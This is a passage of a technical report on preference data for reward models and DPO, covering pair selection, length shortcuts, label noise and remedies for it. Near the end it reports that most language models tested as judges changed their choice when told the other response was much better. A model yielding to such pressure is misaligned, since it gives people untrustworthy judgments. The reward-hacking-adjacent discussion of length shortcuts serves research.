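The result on GSM8K's school mathematics problems is harder to interpret. For reasoning tasks, they advise sampling many answers that are nearly right, yet accuracy rose when they removed medium-scoring answers. They explain that the policy was already strong, so its medium-scoring answers scored close to the correct answers in the test. That is plausible, but it means a developer has to know how the policy's scores compare with those of the test answers before applying the principle. The test was also easier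 for the scoring model than real use would be, because it included only pairs in which the correct answer outscored the wrong one by at least 2 points.

### Which response to reject in direct preference optimisation

Many developers use best-and-worst pairs to train the policy itself with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the policy's implicit reward, which is a constant β times the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training.

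The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 10 and lowered the rejected response's by 10. The implicit reward margin is then 2, and the penalty is 0.13. DPO lowers the penalty by making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

Xiao and colleagues tested how the choice of pair affects DPO. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt from each of four Llama and Mistral models, scored them with ArmoRM and trained each model on its own highest- and lowest-scored responses. Larger samples didn't produce steady gains for any of the four, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse. In a follow-up, that model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length, was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with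 400.

They then kept the highest-scored response as chosen and varied the rejected one. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt.

| Score of the rejected response | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| 1 standard deviation below the mean | 48.3% |
| Mean | 48.2% |
| 1 standard deviation above the mean | 42.3% |
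| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 28.4% |

This experiment measures the trained policy's performance, not how many labels were correct. Under the Gaussian model, the pairs in the first row should have the most accurate labels because they have the widest score gap, yet they produced a policy about 7 points worse than the pairs in the second row did. Labelling errors could still explain part of the drop if ArmoRM badly misjudged some of the responses it scored lowest. The experiment can't separate that from the effect of training on very easy pairs.

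The exact position of the rejected response seems to matter less than avoiding both ends. The second, third and fourth rows are within a point of one another, which is less than the standard error of each win rate (roughly 1.7 points with 805 test prompts). Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the lowest-scored of 5 random responses and choosing the highest-scored of the whole sample. They describe the lowest of 5 as a good stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed scores it is only 1.16 standard deviations below on average, but the table suggests this makes little difference.

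With this rule, performance generally rose as the sample grew from 5 to 200, though Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell slightly between 100 and 200. At 400 samples, that model reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the usual best-and-worst pairs. An earlier study's best result for ordinary DPO with only 5 samples was 48.2%, so the rule seems to prevent the harm from large samples more than it improves on the results from small ones.

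They attribute the harm to overfitting. Best-and-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss of the six types they tracked, but not the best policy. They also argue mathematically that the score gap grows with the sample size, which puts these pairs on the flat part of the logistic function and weakens the training signal. This argument conflates ArmoRM's scores with DPO's implicit reward. The DPO loss depends on the implicit reward, which starts at zero for every response. The argument therefore works only if the policy also separates pairs with a wide score gap more easily, which the low training loss suggests it does.

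### How much the chosen response matters

DPO makes the chosen response more likely, so the quality of that response should matter a lot. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested this with five responses per prompt, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairs of these responses. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on UltraFeedback prompts. Before this training, the model's win rate was 12.7%.

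| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Fourth | 34.5% |
| Best | Third | 34.2% |
| Best | Second | 33.6% |
| Second | Worst | 30.9% |
| Third | Worst | 26.7% |
| Fourth | Worst | 25.8% |

Replacing the worst chosen response in the table with the best one raised the win rate by 10.7 points. Changing the rejected response moved it by at most 2.9 points. A better chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues ran further tests to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the average gap about the same raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical raised the win rate by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

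Another experiment compared DPO with plain imitation of the best responses. For DPO, the rejected responses came from the policy as it trained. The win rates were 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for imitation, which suggests most of the improvement came from copying good answers.

The best-and-worst combination did best here. This need not conflict with the results of Xiao and colleagues, because the worst of five responses is usually much less extreme than the worst of 200 or 400. Best-and-worst pairs from five responses worked well in both studies.

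The theory behind these results uses the same ratio as the reward formula. Pan and colleagues show that if the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, ideal DPO training multiplies each response's original probability by

(how often it is chosen / how often it is rejected)^(1/β)

and rescales the total to 1. For the four equally likely responses at N = 2, with β = 1, A's probability would rise from 25% to 74% and D's would fall to about 2%. With β = 0.1, A would get nearly all the probability. Changing the rejected responses has little effect if it changes only how often bad answers appear among them, because the ratio for those answers is already close to zero.

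These findings are about policies and may not apply to reward models. A policy trained with DPO partly imitates the chosen responses, while a reward model has to score both good and bad responses. In the West-of-N ablation, for example, using the worst response as the rejected one made the reward model more accurate than using a random one.

### Easy pairs and shortcuts

Best-and-worst pairs are easier for a labeller to order, but they are also easier to order by a crude rule such as "longer is better". If length correlates positively with true reward, the best of many responses will usually be longer than the worst. The Gaussian formula for a labeller's accuracy also applies to a rule based on length. The table assumes that every label is correct and that length has a correlation of 0.3 with true reward.

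| N | Pairs in which the chosen response is longer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 16 | 78% |
| 64 | 85% |

The better response is the shorter one in 40% of random pairs, but in only 15% of best-and-worst pairs at N = 64. A reward model that always preferred the longer response would therefore get 85% of those best-and-worst pairs right, but only 60% of random pairs. A developer who tested it on more best-and-worst pairs might think it was working well.

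The Bradley-Terry penalty makes this problem worse, because a pair influences training less as its margin grows. A pair pushes the two rewards apart with 50% of the maximum force at a margin of 0, 12% at a margin of 2, and 0.25% at a margin of 6. If the reward model can give a pair a wide margin using length and a few other surface features, the pair has almost no further effect, and the model may never learn the harder features that explain why the answer was better.

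In this example true quality predicts every label, while length predicts 85% of them, so a reward model with enough data can reduce its penalty by learning more than the length shortcut. Whether it does probably depends on how hard quality is to recognise. Checking each step of a proof is much harder than noticing that an answer is long or stops mid-sentence.

Length doesn't seem to explain why more extreme pairs did worse in the results from Xiao and colleagues. As the number of samples rose from 5 to 400, the ordinary win rate fell from 47.9% to 42.0%, while the length-corrected rate fell from 45.2% to 42.0%. If training on more extreme pairs had mainly taught the policy to write longer answers, the ordinary rate should have fallen less than the corrected one, but it fell more. This check on length is indirect, and the policy could have picked up some other shortcut.

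A developer can look for shortcuts before training by measuring how well simple features, such as length, formatting or whether the answer is complete, predict the labels. If length alone predicts 85% of them, adding pairs in which the better response is shorter would encourage the reward model to learn other features. Such pairs are more common at small N, where labels are also more likely to be wrong.

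## How much do wrong labels harm the reward model?

A reward model can learn to use length as a proxy for quality even when every label is correct. Wrong labels add to the problem, and how much they add depends more on whether the mistakes follow a pattern the reward model can learn than on how many there are.

### Random flips

Suppose each label has the same chance η of pointing the wrong way, whatever the pair. If a share P of annotators prefer A to B, the recorded label favours A with probability

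(1 − η)P + η(1 − P) = (1 − 2η)P + η.

If η is below 0.5, this probability is above 0.5 exactly when P is, so the order stays the same. But the reward margin shrinks, as the table shows for η = 0.2.

| True reward margin | Annotators who prefer A | Labels that favour A after the flips | Reward margin that fits those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |
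| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 1.38 |

The learned margin can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, however much better A is. Random flips also increase the number of labels needed to find out which of two responses of similar quality is better. The increase is a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 at η = 0.2 and 25 at η = 0.4. A developer with a synthetic labeller can often generate that many labels.

Aouad and colleagues found that their √(ln M) law for M comparisons still held when a third of the labels went against the true reward. The fit was looser, with the curve explaining 95% of the variation instead of 99% for their smallest reward model. They suspect that more data is needed to average out the noise.

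### Errors that follow a feature

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a short answer to a long one, and the labeller overrates length. It reverses 40% of the labels that should favour the short answer and none of the others. The short answer then gets 0.6 × 70% = 42% of the labels. Although 28% of the labels are wrong, a reward model that fits them will score the long answer higher. If 28% of the labels had been flipped at random instead, the short answer would still have received about 59% of them.

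*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes the general case using two flip rates, one for each direction, and both can vary from pair to pair. An average error rate below 50% therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward model will learn the right preferences. For that, most labels have to be correct within each kind of pair that the model can tell apart.

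More data doesn't help with errors like these. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues this about human raters whose judgement shifts with their state. In its example, the preference probability shifts from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits the shifted labels exactly has a margin of 0.12 instead of zero, and more labels from the same raters only make that wrong estimate more precise.

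Errors in best-and-worst labels are probably of this second kind. Small errors that vary randomly between responses rarely reverse a pair with a wide score gap, but picking the highest of N scores favours whatever the labeller consistently overrates.

*ABC-Align* (2026) describes a simulation in which the harm can be calculated. Each response is a list of 20 random numbers, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them. A biased teacher uses the same weights plus an error in one fixed direction. Suppose this error is as large as the true weights and unrelated to them, so that the teacher orders 25% of random pairs wrongly. The table gives the results for a reward model that is also a weighted sum and is trained on unlimited data. *ABC-Align* does not report these results, which are calculated from its set-up.

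| Training pairs | Wrong labels | Random pairs the trained reward model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, correct labels with 25% flipped at random | 25% | 0% |
| Random pairs, labelled by the biased teacher | 25% | 25% |
| Best and worst of 64, labelled by the biased teacher | 0.1% | 25% |

In the last row, the chosen response is about 3.3 standard deviations above the rejected one both in true quality and on the irrelevant feature that the teacher overrates. The reward model can't tell from the pairs which difference determined the label, so it weights the two equally, as the teacher does. The few wrong labels cause little of this bias. It comes from the teacher's choice of pairs, which label accuracy doesn't measure.

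Real training should be less extreme, because human-labelled pairs in the training data can contradict the bias, and a pretrained model may detect quality more easily than the irrelevant feature. But real labellers have more than one bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models typically rely on several features that merely correlate with quality, and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer responses in the data.

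### Swapping labels on purpose

The clearest measurements are for randomly flipped labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs. Wu used two models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

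Swapping 10% of the labels lowered test accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The drop was 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%, where DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, accuracy fell to chance. The average reward margin shrank much faster as more labels were swapped. Wu estimates from fitted curves that swapping 16% of labels halves the margin for DeBERTa and swapping 33% halves it for Gemma. For small margins, the flip formula predicts halving at 25%. The models differ in design as well as size, so the experiment can't establish that larger reward models tolerate more noise.

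Accuracy misses this because shrinking every margin equally leaves the order of each pair unchanged. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ordered about 11% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. For accuracy to fall by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. (Retraining on the original labels with a different random seed would also change some pairs.)

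If all margins halve, best-of-N still picks the same responses, and a developer can restore the old scale by doubling the rewards. Narrower margins do harm if the shrinkage is uneven, or if someone uses the margins as confidence values, for example to filter the next batch of synthetic pairs. The shrinkage in Wu's experiment was partly uneven. As the swap rate rose from 0% to 30%, the correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.29, so the reward model relied more on length.

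Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and used the reward model trained on unswapped labels to judge the picks. The gain from selection shrank as the swap rate rose and disappeared at 50%, although the scores each reward model gave its own picks kept rising with N. The size of the decline is uncertain because the judge was also one of the models being compared and would score its own picks highly.

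The harm also depends on which pairs are mislabelled. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the widest margins, the reward signal stayed largely intact. Reversing the 30% with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it, and DeBERTa then ordered 40% of test pairs differently, almost as many as with random labels. Mistakes in best-and-worst pairs also tend to come from close calls, on prompts where all the responses are of similar quality, but Wu reversed every close pair, which makes the error systematic. A labeller that is right on 55% or 60% of close pairs still leaves a weak signal in the right direction, unless its mistakes depend on something like length.

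Afsharrad and colleagues tested the effect of noise in their seven-level preference labels, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one test, they randomly moved labels up or down by one level. Even when they did this to every label, the average RewardBench score was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They call this noise systematic, but it has no consistent direction, and a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into its opposite. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using graded labels than for tolerating biased ones.

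The other test replaced labels with random ones. A random level reverses a preference three times in seven, so replacing 25% of labels reverses about 11% of all labels.

| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed (calculated) | Average RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% |

The scores in the one-level test varied by nearly 4 points without any trend, so the first drop in this table could be due to chance.

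### How noisy are public datasets?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the label noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags an item when a trained model's predictions strongly contradict its label.

| Dataset | Source of the judgements | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
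| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The high figures don't mean that 39% or 48% of the preference labels are wrong. The HH-RLHF count is exactly twice the number of pairs that Wu trained on, so Cleanlab apparently checked each response separately, with chosen responses labeled good and rejected ones labeled bad. When a poor response is chosen over a worse one, Cleanlab may flag its "good" label even though the preference label is right. This probably inflates the SHP figure too, since SHP also consists of comparisons.

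The low figures may be too low for the opposite reason. Cleanlab finds labels that don't fit the pattern in the rest of the data. If a language model gives every long answer an extra point, the extra point is part of the pattern, and a model trained on those ratings will reproduce it. UltraFeedback's 6% is therefore evidence that its ratings are consistent, not that they are right. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months after its release, until somebody inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples. (The 6% estimate may refer to a corrected version.)

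### What the remedies assume

Qu and colleagues compared variants of DPO on noisy labels. They reversed 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random in two datasets and trained Llama-2-7B on each version. GPT-5.1 then compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained by standard DPO. The table gives wins minus losses, as a percentage of comparisons.

| Method | Summaries, 20% / 30% / 40% reversed | Dialogue, 20% / 30% / 40% reversed |
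|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | −22 / −24 / −15 | −21 / −21 / −9 |
| Loss corrected for the flip rate | +33 / +41 / +41 | +25 / +33 / +22 |
| Learned weights | +48 / +53 / +50 | +45 / +61 / +24 |

These results are for policies, and all the errors were random flips, which suits the first two methods well.

Soft labels, which *CREAM* also used, set the target preference probability to a value such as 0.8 instead of 1. Using them assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. For best-and-worst pairs, their one clear use is to give the reward model a finite target margin. But they don't correct reversed labels. If 20% of labels are already reversed, a true margin of 2 shrinks to 0.99, and softening by another 20% shrinks it to 0.56. That may be why soft labels did worse than standard DPO in every test. They don't remove a labeller's bias either, because a softened wrong label still favours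 the wrong response.

The second method subtracts the expected effect of the flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the formula as

corrected loss = [ (1 − η) × loss on the recorded label − η × loss on the reversed label ] / (1 − 2η).

When η = 0.2, the loss weights the recorded label by 1.33 and the reversed label by −0.33. Averaged over random flips, this weighted loss equals the loss on clean labels, so training on it recovers the true margins. The developer has to know η, and it has to be the same for every pair, but a labeller's error rate is unknown and varies between pairs. In the Gaussian model at N = 64, the labeller's error rate was 0.4% on ordinary prompts and 39% on prompts whose responses hardly differed.

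The correction can also make a systematic error worse. A labeller with fixed scores always gives the same pair the same label, so no opposite labels balance it, and the corrected loss keeps falling as the margin widens. At a margin of 6, the ordinary loss's gradient is almost zero, but the corrected loss still pushes the two rewards apart with a gradient 34% as large as the ordinary loss's maximum, even if the label is wrong.

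Reweighting gives suspect labels less influence, and in principle it can cancel a systematic error. In the example where the short answer should have received 70% of the labels but received 42%, each label in its favour needs 3.2 times the weight of a label against it. But calculating that ratio requires knowing the 70% figure, and if the labeller always picks the long answer, reweighting can't correct the error because no labels favour the short one.

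Qu and colleagues instead train a small network to set the weights. They train it for consistency, meaning that the reward model should prefer the same response after the prompt is machine-translated into Chinese and back. On the summaries with 20% of labels reversed, the average weight was 0.72 for intact labels and 0.33 for reversed ones. On the dialogues with 40% reversed, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished the two groups. The consistency test would miss a bias towards long answers, because translating the prompt doesn't change the responses.

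Discarding suspect labels has a similar weakness. SelectiveRM, proposed by Pan, Yang and colleagues, drops items whose labels disagree with those of similar responses, and uses the estimated noise rate to decide how many to drop. With 20% random flips, it raised the share of variation in the true labels explained by the reward model from 9% to 31% on HelpSteer and from 64% to 77% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best rival method reached 28% and 75%. Pan, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail if the noise resembles a genuine pattern. If a labeller overrates nearly every long answer in some group, the few correct labels disagree with those of similar answers, so the filter would remove them.

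If a developer already suspects a particular feature, removing its influence is more direct, but it can remove too much. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which two methods of reducing the link between length and reward also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer, both methods more than doubled the failure rate. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a narrower target, which is only that length should never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. It varies the length of answers to school mathematics problems without changing whether they are correct.

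### What human checks can add

Human checks work without a model of the labeller's errors, as long as the checkers don't share those errors. The checkers should see both responses without the label. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between pairs of chatbot replies and then explained their choices. On some trials, the screen showed the reply they had not chosen, and they noticed only 18 of 200 such swaps. People who are shown a label and asked to confirm it may accept a wrong one just as readily. Language models aren't a safe substitute for human checkers, since most of those Wu tested usually changed their choice when told that the other response was much better.

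Checks can also reveal which kind of error a dataset has. Suppose checkers judge 400 pairs and prefer the longer response in 250 of them and the shorter in 150. If the labels differ from 5 of the 250 verdicts (2%) and 30 of the 150 (20%), the errors depend on length. Random flips would produce about the same rate in both groups.

A small set of human-checked pairs can then correct for errors in a large synthetic dataset. Prediction-powered methods, which include *ABC-Align*, start from the loss on all the labeller's labels. In their basic form, they add the loss on the human labels for the checked pairs and subtract the loss on the labeller's labels for those same pairs. If the checked pairs are a random sample, the labeller's errors cancel on average, even if they follow a pattern. The correction is imprecise when the sample is small.

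It also fixes only the labels, while best-and-worst selection can bias the pairs themselves. In the biased-teacher example, checking 1,000 best-and-worst labels would find about one mistake. If the developer instead judged 1,000 random pairs from the policy, they would find that the reward model gets a quarter of them wrong, and they could then add those pairs to the training data.
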